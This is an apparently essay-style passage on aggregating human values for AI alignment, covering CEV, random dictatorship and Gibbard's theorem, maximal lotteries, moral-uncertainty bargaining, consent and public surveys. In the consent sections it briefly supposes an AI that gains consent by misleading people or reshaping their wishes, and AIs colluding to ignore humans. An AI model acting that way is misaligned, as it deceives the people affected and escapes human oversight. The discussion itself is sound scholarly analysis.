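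Their method therefore starts from people's written reasons. A language model turns each reason into a general principle, software groups similar principles, and the model summarises each group. The method keeps the principles that best predict which replies people preferred. It does something similar with PRISM respondents' descriptions of how an AI should behave, but ranks those principles by how closely the statements in each group agree. Bell and colleagues included these descriptions because raters seldom mention dangers that today's models already avoid. The final list had five principles from each source.

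They compared it with a list that an older method had inferred from preferences alone. Of 51 people who saw both lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI in the United States. When 50 other people judged the principles one at a time, without seeing the lists, agreement did not clearly differ between the two sets, and the older list's principles scored slightly higher for fairness. A specification can apparently be better or worse than its parts, and a survey that asks about each principle separately would miss this. But the comparison doesn't show that reasons made the difference, because only the new list drew on the PRISM descriptions.

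Bell and colleagues also trained a small model on each list. The two models did about equally well on standard tests of knowledge and bias. On 100 requests designed to provoke harmful replies, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of replies from the model trained on the new list and 37% of replies from the other model. Bell and colleagues still call their list only a candidate. Because software chose principles that none of the original respondents had seen, the researchers want developers to discuss the list with the people concerned and get their approval before using it.

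*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes to keep revising such documents, in this case for AI models that countries build for their own use. Citizens would repeatedly help to draft, test and refine the constitution. Each provision would be labeled settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay on record instead of disappearing into an average. In a computer simulation, the process held up when half of the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as 75% of the members of the deliberating body acted in good faith, but the simulation can't show how real citizens would behave. The labels resemble Yudkowsky's condition that an AI should leave matters open where people's wishes diverge, but a chatbot still has to respond to questions about contested provisions, and someone has to choose what it does by default.

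## Random selection among candidate value functions

The critic on LessWrong thought that selecting at random from "constructible volition functions" could be even worse than opinion polls. Whether that is right depends on what goes into the hat. At least three procedures fit the description:

- In a *uniform draw*, every value function that somebody could construct has the same chance.
- In a *random dictatorship*, a lottery picks one actual person, and the AI adopts that person's values for everyone.
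- In a *weighted draw*, the designer keeps a pool of candidates and gives a better chance to those that fit the evidence, including survey answers.

### A uniform draw against a rough survey

The critic's wording suggests a uniform draw. Suppose that a value function is a list of twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether animal pain counts and whether people may refuse help, and that an AI will do serious harm unless all twenty are right. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible lists, so a uniform draw finds the right one about once in a million tries. A survey that gets each feature right with a probability of 0.9 gets them all right with a probability of

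0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

The survey is more than 100,000 times as likely to succeed, but it still fails about seven times in eight.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the survey's errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one feature doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another. Real errors often have a common cause. If the only possible error were a misprint that reversed every answer, a survey with 90% accuracy on each feature would get all twenty right 90% of the time. If every survey got exactly two features wrong, each feature could still be right 90% of the time, but no survey would get all twenty right. The chance of getting all twenty right could therefore be anything from 0 to 90%. The one-in-a-million chance for the random draw doesn't depend on this assumption, because every list is equally likely to be drawn.

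A starting point doesn't have to be perfect, since later steps can correct it. If those steps can fix up to three wrong features, and errors are again assumed to be independent, the survey is good enough 87% of the time and the random draw about 0.1% of the time.

A poll can do worse than the draw if most respondents share a mistake. A survey of white voters in 1800 might have been certain to get slavery wrong, in which case it could not have produced a fully correct list. The draw would still have had its one-in-a-million chance of producing one, but that chance is too small to be a good reason to use it. Apart from cases like this, the critic's remark holds for a uniform draw.

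It isn't clear what counts as a uniform draw, because the odds depend on how the designer divides up the options. If the designer lists only protecting wilderness and not protecting it, half of the functions protect it. If the designer lists strict, moderate, light and no protection, three quarters do. If any computer program can count as a value function, there are infinitely many, and no lottery can give each the same chance.

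### Drawing one person

Choosing a person at random is much safer than choosing a list at random, because people already agree on a lot. For example, hardly anyone wants a solar system full of paperclips. Suppose that nearly everyone is right about sixteen of the twenty features and has a 50% chance of being right about each of the other four. A random person then has all twenty right about one time in sixteen, or 6%, which is not far below the survey's 12%.

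This procedure still needs interviews or brain scans to find out what the chosen person wants, but only for that one person. Questioning a thousand people for twenty minutes each takes more than 300 hours, which could instead be spent questioning one person in depth.

Random selection can occasionally produce a terrible result. Yudkowsky imagines a man named Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Dennis would have almost no influence on a poll, but if the lottery picked him, he would own the world. Drawing more people and taking the majority view reduces this risk. If 60% of the population favours some policy, one randomly chosen person will favour it 60% of the time, whereas a majority of 145 randomly chosen people will favour it about 99% of the time.

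### Gibbard's theorem

Random dictatorship is one of very few rules under which nobody can gain by lying. Suppose everyone puts a ballot ranking the options into a hat, and the organisers draw one and choose its first option. An honest ballot gets you your favourite if it is drawn, and your ballot makes no difference if someone else's is drawn.

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, identified which other schemes have this property. He considered schemes in which each voter ranks a finite list of options without ties, and the rankings determine each option's chance of winning. Such a scheme is strategyproof if no voter can increase their expected value with a false ranking, whatever the other ballots contain and however strongly the voter prefers some options to others. He proved that every strategyproof scheme is a lottery between simpler schemes. In each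 simpler scheme, either only one voter has any influence or only two fixed options can win.

The organisers could draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them. Nobody has a reason to lie, but if the draw produces two bad options, one of them wins even though everybody would have preferred a third. One can rule this out by requiring that an option never wins if everyone ranks some other option above it. With at least three options, random dictatorships are then the only rules left that give nobody a reason to lie, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. Each voter's chance of being drawn as dictator must be fixed in advance, but the chances need not be equal. If the rule must also treat all voters alike, the chances are equal, and a group with 30% of the population has a 30% chance of getting its way.

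A random dictatorship removes people's reason to exaggerate when a powerful AI will act on their answers. Gibbard nevertheless considered his theorem bad news and called such lotteries "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide. Relying less on chance doesn't solve the problem, because Barbera (1977), in *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms*, proved that if a rule respects unanimous wishes and doesn't leave "too much" to chance, either voters can manipulate it or it has a dictator.

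The condition about ties matters for value functions because nobody cares about everything. If the lottery picks someone with no opinion about birds, the AI might let birds die out even though everyone else would mind. The lottery could draw a second person to decide whatever the first doesn't care about. But according to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no version of the lottery that allows ties is both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker form of strategyproofness.

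### Compromises that nobody ranks first

A random dictatorship can only choose somebody's favourite. Suppose three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the population. Each values its own favourite at 1 and the other groups' favourites at 0, and all three value a compromise at 0.9. Each group gets its favourite with a probability equal to its share of the population, so the groups' expected values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The compromise would give every group 0.9, but it cannot be chosen because it is nobody's favourite.

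A cleverer strategyproof lottery couldn't remove this flaw. Gibbard used a similar compromise to prove another corollary, that a strategyproof scheme with at least three options has one permanent dictator if it never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one. A designer who relies on rankings therefore can't have honesty, shared influence and good compromises all at once.

Expected values also don't show how much the possible results differ. A group with an expected value of 0.3 might be certain to get 30% of what it wants, or it might have a 30% chance of getting everything and otherwise get nothing. If an AI answers millions of separate questions, the designer can draw a new person for each, and every group will get its way on about its share of them. In this example, a single draw for the whole future leaves everyone outside the chosen group with nothing. But when decisions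 depend on each other, separate draws can produce decisions that conflict. One person might decide to build a hospital, and the next might refuse to hire doctors.

*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) looks for a single rule for repeated decisions, rather than selecting a voter at random. The rule must agree with each type of voter in proportion to its numbers. If 30% of voters rank the options the same way, the rule's rankings must agree with theirs on at least 30% of pairs of options.

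### Random choice in model training

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study random dictatorship as a way to align AI models. They assume that a reply has measurable features, such as how cautious or detailed it is, and that its value to a person is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that differ between people. A model's effect on everyone then depends only on the average amount of each feature in its replies.

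Drawing one person to settle every question therefore has the same expected value for everybody as drawing a new person each time. The developer doesn't have to hold a lottery either, because a single model can vary its replies to match the lottery's average effect, exactly in most cases and as closely as one likes in the rest. This argument relies heavily on the assumption of weighted sums, which rules out decisions that depend on each other, like those about the hospital and its doctors.

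In the worst case, the loss of total welfare has no limit. Suppose that 90 people slightly prefer spoken replies, worth 1 to each of them, and 10 deaf people need written ones, worth 20 to each. Speech has a total value of 90 and writing 200. The draw chooses speech nine times in ten, so the expected total is 101. Wojtowicz and colleagues found much milder losses in real data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, because people's preferences there didn't have this pattern. But in the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 participants did worse under each of random dictatorship, standard training and maximising total welfare than they would have with a coin toss between replies.

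They also show that developers may already be using something like a random dictatorship. When developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one model to them, the model has the same average effect as drawing a rater at random for each question and copying that rater's choice, provided users ask the same mix of questions as the raters saw. Each person's chance of being "dictator" then depends on how many comparisons they supplied, and people who supplied none have no chance.

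To run a random dictatorship deliberately, a developer needs to know who made which comparisons. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose that half of one population ranks A above B above C, and the other half ranks C above B above A. In a second population, half rank B above A above C, and the other half rank C above A above B. Every pair of options splits both populations evenly, so the pooled data are identical. But a random dictatorship would choose A or C in the first population and B or C in the second.

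### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery uses chance only where majorities don't settle the matter. Take any two lotteries over the options, draw a winner from each, and count how many people prefer one winner to the other. A lottery is maximal if, on average, no other lottery beats it in this contest. Write M for the table of majority margins, where each entry is the number of people who prefer one option to another minus the number who prefer the reverse. Then a lottery π is maximal if

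πᵀMπ′ ≥ 0 for every lottery π′

If one option beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always chooses it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery chooses at random, like the best strategy in rock, paper, scissors. When Ana, Ben and Cara ranked liberty, safety and equality, each value beat one of the others by two votes to one, so each gets a probability of 1/3. When the margins differ, each value's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For example, if liberty beats safety by 10 votes, safety beats equality by 20, and equality beats liberty by 30, then liberty gets 1/3, safety 1/2 and equality 1/6.

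Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose these lotteries as a replacement for standard training on human feedback, which they say effectively uses the Borda count. The Borda count can reject an option that most people put first, as it did in the earlier example with five voters, where a maximal lottery would have chosen A. They prove that a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer to those of any rival model, approximates a maximal lottery. In small controlled experiments, this approach followed the majority and handled cycles better than standard training did. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) extends the idea to evaluating AI models.

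Standard training can follow the Borda count or work like drawing a random rater, depending on how the model uses what it has learned. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses between replies with probabilities that reflect the raters' disagreement, whereas Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that further training makes it give the top-scoring reply almost every time. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so real systems probably fall between the two.

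Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities. In the example with groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, the largest group's favourite beats everything else, so the lottery gives that group a value of 1 and the other two groups 0. The compromise wins only if no group has a majority. With groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, the compromise beats each group's favourite by at least 60% to 40%, and the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that maximal lotteries can't guarantee even a weak form of proportional influence.

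They also give up the protection against lying. Brandt, Lederer and Romen note in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* that, by Gibbard's theorem, no strategyproof scheme can always choose an option that beats every other in a majority vote.

### Sampling from a weighted pool

A random dictatorship deals with disagreement between people, whereas a weighted pool deals with a designer's uncertainty about what people want. If 30% of respondents would protect wilderness, a random dictatorship gives protection a 30% chance. A designer using a weighted pool might be nearly certain that 30% of people care about wilderness and 70% don't. More evidence would reduce the designer's uncertainty but not make the two groups agree.

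Dewey's agent keeps a pool of candidate value functions, and survey answers could be part of the evidence that changes their probabilities. Dewey proposed that the agent choose the action with the highest average value across the candidates, weighted by those probabilities. The agent could instead draw one candidate at random and act on it alone.

In the example with twenty features, suppose that every list was equally likely before the survey. Each survey answer then has a 0.9 probability of being correct, and a draw from the pool matches it with the same probability. The draw is right about a feature if it matches a correct answer or differs from a wrong one, so its chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Its chance of getting all twenty right is 0.82²⁰, or about 2%. That is far better than the one in a million chance without the survey, but accepting the survey's answers succeeds 12% of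 the time, because the draw adds its own errors to the survey's.

Averaging can also find an action that no single candidate would recommend. Suppose there are two candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3:

| Action | Score under the first candidate (0.7) | Score under the second candidate (0.3) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Y | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Z | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Maximising the average leads to Z, with an expected score of 8. Sampling leads to X 70% of the time and Y 30% of the time, so its expected score is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 3 = 5.8. Sampling can never have a higher expected score than maximising by the agent's own probabilities, because maximising picks the action with the highest average.

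Sampling does have an advantage when the candidates' scores aren't on a common scale. Multiplying all of the second candidate's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its ranking of the actions, but it gives Y the highest average. A sampling agent would still choose Y only 30% of the time, because the size of a candidate's scores doesn't affect its chance of being drawn.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss the same problem for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. One remedy is to rescale each theory's scores so that they cover the same range, but then irrelevant options can affect the result. In their example, Abdullah has to choose between applications for a grant and is unsure whether animals count morally:

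| Application | Score if all sentient animals count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah gives the two theories equal weight and rescales each to run from 0 to 1. With only the first three applications, eradicating the disease wins with an average of 0.7, against 0.5 for each of the others. Adding the migraine research, which scores −50, stretches the first theory's range and shrinks the differences between the other three. Cash now wins, with 0.93 against 0.91, even though nobody would fund the migraine research. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that setting the scale using only options that aren't inferior to some other option on every theory would prevent this. A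 random draw doesn't have the problem, because it depends only on what each theory ranks first.

### A draw as the fallback in bargaining

Another way to avoid a common scale is to treat the moral theories as if they were negotiators. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt adapt the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from a fallback, the result if the parties can't agree. Let pᵢ be the probability of theory i, uᵢ its score for an option and dᵢ its score for the fallback. The solution is the option, or mixture of options, that maximises

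(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

An option is eligible only if its score under every theory is at least as high as the fallback's. Multiplying one theory's scores by 1,000 multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Moral theories don't really negotiate, so someone has to choose the fallback. One natural candidate is a draw that selects each theory's favourite option with probability pᵢ. The three groups of people could bargain with the same fallback, which is worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to them. The compromise improves on these values by 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, and no mixture of the options gives a higher product of these gains. The bargaining solution is therefore the compromise, which the draw would have missed. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the draw similarly when they suggest maximising total welfare provided nobody does worse than under a random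 dictatorship.

People could manipulate this by misreporting their values. If the 60% group claimed that the compromise was worth only 0.61 to it, the solution would become a lottery with a 41% chance of that group's favourite and a 59% chance of the compromise. The group's true expected value would rise from 0.9 to 0.94, while the other groups' would fall to 0.53.

The result also depends on whether the parties bargain over several decisions together or one at a time. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Jenny, who is split equally between two theories and faces two decisions. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give her charity budget either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. The scores under the two theories are:

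| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

The first theory puts most weight on extinction and the second on not killing. If Jenny bargains over both decisions together, the outcome follows each theory on the issue it weights most, and both score 9. If she bargains over them separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, so all four combinations are equally likely and both theories score 0 on average. An AI that drew a new person for every question would also miss this kind of exchange.

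The Nash solution also treats a sure division as no better than a gamble with the same expected value. Someone torn between charities for the poor and for animals could split the money or toss a suitably weighted coin to decide which charity gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximising the weighted average, but in the published version of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* they call this an open question.

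### Yudkowsky's dice

Yudkowsky allows a small role for chance in CEV. Many programs use a random seed, a number that determines all their supposedly random choices. He jokes that the right seed might make somebody ruler of Australia, but he sees little point in fighting over it. He proposes rolling thirteen six-sided dice to choose the seed, then auctioning them on eBay as the dice that decided humanity's fate. His example seeds are 32-bit numbers, of which there are about 4.3 billion. Twelve dice have only about 2.2 billion possible results, so covering every seed takes at least thirteen.

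The random selection is between runs of a procedure that the programmers already consider satisfactory, not between people's values. Yudkowsky accepted that such runs might end in different places, as long as each was a nice place to live. If people turned out to want a particular seed, the procedure could take that into account when it rewrote itself. Random selection also gives nobody a reason to fight over the seed in advance. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the young AI to stop rather than choose at random.

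In the example with twenty features, suppose a survey has correctly settled seventeen and people don't mind how the other three turn out. Eight lists remain, all acceptable, so rolling an eight-sided die to choose one does no harm. But if the three features do matter and only one of the eight lists is right, the roll will pick a wrong list seven times in eight. Random selection is therefore safe only if the designer has already ruled out the unacceptable candidates.

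People may object even to a fair lottery. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) reports that, in its author's experience, most voters strongly dislike random dictatorship. Some don't want minorities to have any chance of winning, an objection the author thinks unreasonable. Others worry that someone who disliked the result could secretly discard it and draw again. Holding the draw in public would help prevent this. A survey could also ask which features people are willing to leave to chance, though a feature that 10% of them care about deeply may not count as a tie, even if the other 90% are indifferent.

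## Asking people in order to gain their consent

The student on LessWrong called it a bit futile to ask everybody. The commenter who had proposed the interviews replied that the forms of democracy matter mainly for political reasons. On this view, the main purpose of consulting people is to gain humanity's consent to a compromise, and finding the best compromise, by whatever standard, is secondary.

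The compromise would also be temporary. The commenter wanted a constitution that guaranteed repeated consultation as people got used to immortality, enhanced minds and other novelties, rather than a single opinion survey extrapolated forever. People who expect to live for eighty years can't say much about how a society of thousand-year-olds should share out its houses. The commenter later said that Goertzel's Coherent Aggregated Volition, which summarises people's present views and changes with them, was closer to this idea than CEV was.

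A survey can accurately estimate what people want without gaining their consent. A random sample of 1,000 people can give a good estimate of what everyone thinks, but those 1,000 can't consent on behalf of the rest. Anyone in the sample who refuses has also not consented, even though one refusal barely changes the estimate.

### Taking part, agreeing, and being likely to agree

Suppose that Fred fills in a questionnaire about wilderness. He may not know that developers will use his answers to build an AI. He consents to the project only if he knows what the developers intend to do, is free to refuse, and would change something by refusing. Most surveys for AI developers get people's participation but not their consent. For example, the people whose ratings OpenAI used when revising its Model Spec never saw the final proposals.

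Hypothetical consent is a prediction that a person would agree if they understood the proposal. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious patient. If the patient is awake, doctors have to ask, and they can't ignore a refusal just because they are confident the patient would have agreed if better informed.

CEV relies mostly on hypothetical consent. Yudkowsky intends the extrapolation to cover whether people want an AI to act on their extrapolated volitions at all. If they don't, the AI should replace itself with something they do want, or shut down. He applies this even to people who would object to being predicted by a machine without an immortal soul. This is a useful safeguard against a project that everyone would reject on reflection. But the AI consults models of people, and the people themselves may never hear about it.

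### An AI that needs nobody's permission

The student was not persuaded, arguing that a powerful AI, friendly or not, could enforce whatever goals its designers gave it and so would not need anyone's consent. A project that wanted public support could claim to be consulting humanity and then not do it, because the political reasons for consulting people would no longer matter once the AI was running. The student added that a constitution would be worthless unless it was part of the AI's goals.

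This is a good reason not to trust a mere promise to consult people. But it doesn't show that their consent is unimportant. A surgeon is also physically able to operate on a patient who has refused, and the refusal still matters. Consent also has practical value before the AI exists, when other people can still obstruct the project or start a rival one. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic, and people who have agreed to it have less reason to fight.

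The commenter accepted the point about the constitution, but had assumed that the constitution would be part of the AI's goals. The AI would then consult people even when nobody could force it to. This goal is hard to specify, because an AI that aims to obtain consent could do so by misleading people or changing what they want, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's calculation.

Asking repeatedly doesn't remove this danger, because people who approve the second constitution will have lived for years under the first. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, quotes Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. The commenter wanted to ask again because people get used to new conditions, but this can also lead them to accept conditions they had good reason to refuse. Asking again protects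 people only if they can still undo the earlier decisions and the AI doesn't control what they hear before they answer.

Someone also has to write the options for each round. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) studies voting rules for moral views that differ between people and change over history. Its demonstrations used answers that a language model wrote to match chosen moral outlooks, and deliberately included near-copies of some answers. This is a sensible test because adding options can change the winner under some rules, including the Borda count.

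The commenter also replied that no single AI need be all-powerful. The commenter thought it should be possible to create a society of slightly less powerful AIs, each needing the others' consent to continue existing, but left the defence of this claim for another discussion. If there are five equally powerful AIs and any three can shut down another, each needs at least two of the other four to tolerate it, but none needs any human's consent. If all five had goals that ignored people, they could agree to ignore people. The arrangement helps only if enough of the AIs already aim to respect human consent, in which case they could stop an AI whose builders had not consulted people.

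### The sign-off and the Last Judge

In the last step of the interviewing plan, people sign off on an account of what they believe. This step comes closest to asking for consent, because they can refuse to sign off.

People asked to sign off on the account can also catch mistakes in it. Interviews with a large part of humanity would produce too much material for anyone to read, so a language model would probably draft the summary. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues, who found that such summaries systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. Members of a minority might notice that their view was missing, but the organisers would have to ask them and count their refusals separately. *Justice After Identity* (2026) warns that models may also write polished reconciliations where people still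 disagree. For example, Ana and Ben could both sign a statement that AI should treat people fairly while having opposite rules in mind.

Yudkowsky's Last Judge would act at the end of the process, with the power to switch the machine off after seeing the predicted outcome. The programmers would choose someone tolerant and broad-minded. Yudkowsky was unsure whether the theory of safe AI would require a judge, and thought it would be hard to set one up safely. If the first attempt failed, the programmers could try another procedure, but he thought they should need no more than about three attempts. Choosing among three results would give them log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits.

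| | Who decides | What they look at | What they can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewer's sign-off | The people interviewed | An account of what they believe now | Yes, no, or a correction |
| Last Judge | One person the programmers choose | The predicted outcome of the extrapolation | Yes or no |
| Direct vote | Everyone, once their decisions match their volitions | The question itself | Their own choice |

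A project could use both the sign-off, to check what goes into the extrapolation, and the judge, to check what comes out. The judge is a much weaker form of consent, because one person decides for everybody and nobody else sees the outcome.

The judge may also reject good outcomes. Yudkowsky thinks even a good future is guaranteed to include something that would horrify people today, and he asks whether they should have a veto over it. Suppose half of the possible outcomes are good, and the judge rejects 90% of the bad ones but also 40% of the good ones. Then about 86% of the approved outcomes are good, but so are about 31% of the rejected ones. Yudkowsky argues that switching the AI off leaves humanity no worse off than before. That is true if nothing else changes, but he also feared that a careless project would build a dangerous AI in the meantime.

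People might give better-informed consent if the AI explained its decisions to them. Yudkowsky guessed that this would do harm, because people should work out their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for answers. He wanted a CEV that would "shut up and help". He also denied that it would have any moral authority, so people would remain free to disagree with it. But they would find it hard to give informed consent to its decisions without knowing the reasons.

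### From extrapolation to direct voting

Yudkowsky expected people's actual decisions to gain influence over time. A person's impulsive decision already counts for something in their extrapolated volition, though it may be overridden if their future self would predictably be horrified by it. In his view, direct voting is a bad idea only because people's decisions don't match their volitions. As people become wiser and better informed, their decisions and volitions should converge, until their votes could determine their volitions. The programmers would not need to set a date or write a special rule for this. Until then, he hoped CEV would give humanity a breathing space to grow up.

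The commenter's constitution would let people vote from the beginning, whereas under CEV they would have to wait until their votes agreed well enough with the extrapolation. That is a bad test of whether people are ready if the extrapolation is wrong. If it gave the wrong answer to 30% of yes-or-no questions, perfectly wise people would vote against it on all of those questions, and the AI would treat their disagreement as a sign that they weren't ready. If the extrapolation is nearly always right, giving people control is safer but changes less, since they would overrule very few of the AI's decisions.

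People may want to decide things for themselves even if they sometimes decide badly. In CEV's defence, a good extrapolation would take that wish into account and let Fred vote earlier. But the AI would still judge how strong his wish was.

### Principles that people can endorse despite disagreement

Even if 99% of humanity agreed to one account of what people want, about 80 million people would have refused. One response is to seek agreement on principles for dealing with disagreement. Gabriel, who wrote his paper at the AI company DeepMind, argues that finding such principles is the central problem for theorists of alignment.

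Gabriel reaches this conclusion by comparing the things an AI could align with. An AI that follows instructions may take them too literally, as when King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. People's intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and their behaviour reveals bad choices as well as good ones. Informed preferences, which come closest to extrapolated volition, avoid many mistakes. But Gabriel, following the philosopher David Hume, holds that a fully informed person who reasons well could still have any goal, including harming others. An AI that served people's objective interests would be less likely to harm anyone, but it would still need a way to settle conflicts between those interests. Scapegoating an innocent person, for example, could serve a society's collective interest by preventing violence and still be wrong.

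Gabriel concludes that AI needs moral principles. People hold many reasonable moral beliefs that conflict, and he wants to avoid some people simply imposing their views on others. He therefore looks for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection despite their disagreements, rather than trying to find the true moral theory and build it in. For example, two people who disagree about abortion might both accept that an AI should give accurate information to anyone who asks about it, without pressing them either way.

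Gabriel argues that an AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. On his view, a survey therefore can't establish that a principle is right. *Justice After Identity* similarly treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment, but not as the final standard for it. A survey can still help to show whether people endorse a principle, because that is a fact about people. What they would endorse on reflection is harder to measure, because an interviewer can observe only what they endorse after the reflection they have actually done. The researcher has to predict what they would consent to if they reflected further.

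### Surveys on reflection procedures

In 2022 Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 online workers in the United States to find out whether people who disagree about moral questions might agree on how to resolve them. About 20% of respondents strongly agreed that early abortion was immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed. Most of those who did not think it immoral said they would keep that opinion even given strong scientific evidence that the fetus was conscious. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds on a moral belief in the next ten years.

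Respondents then rated seven ways of completing a sentence that began "A good social policy":

- is created by a representative body, such as an elected government
- is created by world-class experts
- maximises happiness
- has the consent of most people
- has the approval of my friends and family
- comes from thinking really long about the issue
- results from a debate between well-intentioned experts who disagree

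They rated these under four conditions. The first described no particular society. The second described a future society in which everyone is much smarter than the smartest people today, better educated than today's professors, and intent on finding the best solution. In the third, that society's procedures reached a conclusion opposite to the respondent's moral belief, and in the fourth, that opposite conclusion was specifically about abortion.

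On average, respondents leaned toward agreement in 27 of the 28 combinations. The exception was following friends and family when they reached the opposite view to the respondent's on abortion. Democracy was the most popular choice, while ratings for experts and for friends and family were closer to neutral. Agreement was higher for the ideal society and lower when the result went against the respondent's view, most of all on abortion. The researchers read this as mild evidence that people's support for such procedures is robust. They cautioned that survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they are asked, that people may act differently in real life, and that the questions did not mention AI. The sample was also not nationally representative.

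In a follow-up survey, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to make the result disappear by changing the questions. Agreement changed little when they reversed the answer scale or asked how good the outcome would be. It fell when the decision-makers had different political or moral views from the respondent, and when the question reminded respondents that people have flaws. *Reflection Mechanisms as an Alignment Target*, a workshop paper on both surveys, describes the main results as robust in standard settings but weaker under such adversarial questions.

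Respondents agreed much less often when benevolent AIs made the decisions instead of wise future humans. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe concluded that people will hand power to a procedure as long as they think trustworthy humans control it. They describe the switch from humans to AIs as the only difference between the two scenarios, but in the human version everyone in society had become wise, whereas in the AI version every decision-maker was an AI. Respondents may therefore have objected more to losing their say than to AIs making the decisions.

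A third survey, published in March 2023 with their colleague Beth Barnes, asked another 1,000 Americans how AI systems should get their instructions. It covered a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee. The researchers ran trials until participants could explain what such systems might do. According to the summary in the forum post *Aligned with who*, respondents ranked the sources of instructions in this order:

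1. The AI considers many possible outcomes and takes the action it believes is best for society.
2. The AI asks a wide range of people what they prefer, or does what it believes its users would do if they had a very long time to think. These two were roughly tied.
3. The AI follows its users' values.
4. The AI follows the wishes of the company that made it.

Users' values did well for the assistant and the robot but not for the government adviser. The researchers said they had not tried to find the best reflection procedure or work out how to build one into an AI.

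### Support for extrapolation or for familiar words

Respondents gave low ratings to the company's wishes, so these results don't simply reflect a habit of saying yes. But most of the phrases they liked are hard to object to. "Maximises happiness" and "best for society" describe good results but not how to reach them. Someone who agrees with all seven completions also hasn't said whether voters or experts should prevail when they favour different policies.

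Of the seven, "thinking really long" is the closest to extrapolation. Its rating barely changed between the unspecified society and the ideal one, and the researchers suggested that people may see long thought as improving values regardless of who does it. Respondents may also have expected it to prove them right, since the vast majority thought the procedures would produce results a bit closer to their own view. This expectation correlated with agreement, but always at less than 0.5, so it accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the ratings. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) notes that when people reflect without any structure, they typically rehearse reasons for the position they already hold. If that is what respondents had in mind, they were agreeing to something much less disruptive than CEV.

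The third survey includes an option closer to CEV, in which an AI predicts what people would do after thinking for a very long time. But this option covers only the AI's users and leaves out most of Yudkowsky's conditions. It roughly tied with asking a wide range of people, so the survey provides no evidence that the public prefers extrapolation to consultation.

*Aligned with who* points out that the most popular option gives the AI the most discretion, although respondents to the follow-up survey were wary of AI decision-makers. The post suggests the difference may be noise or arise because AIs made all the decisions in the follow-up's scenario. The assistant, adviser and robot in the third survey all work for people, who could presumably overrule them.

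A survey measuring consent to extrapolation would describe a particular decision that the respondent dislikes, say that an AI had predicted they would come to favour it, and ask whether the AI should go ahead while they still objected. The researchers could tell some respondents that they would be able to reverse the decision later, and tell others that they would not. Before respondents rate the prediction, the researchers could also ask them to explain, step by step, how the AI would reach it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* describes a 2013 study in which explaining step by step how policies work made people's attitudes to them less extreme and increased their intellectual humility.
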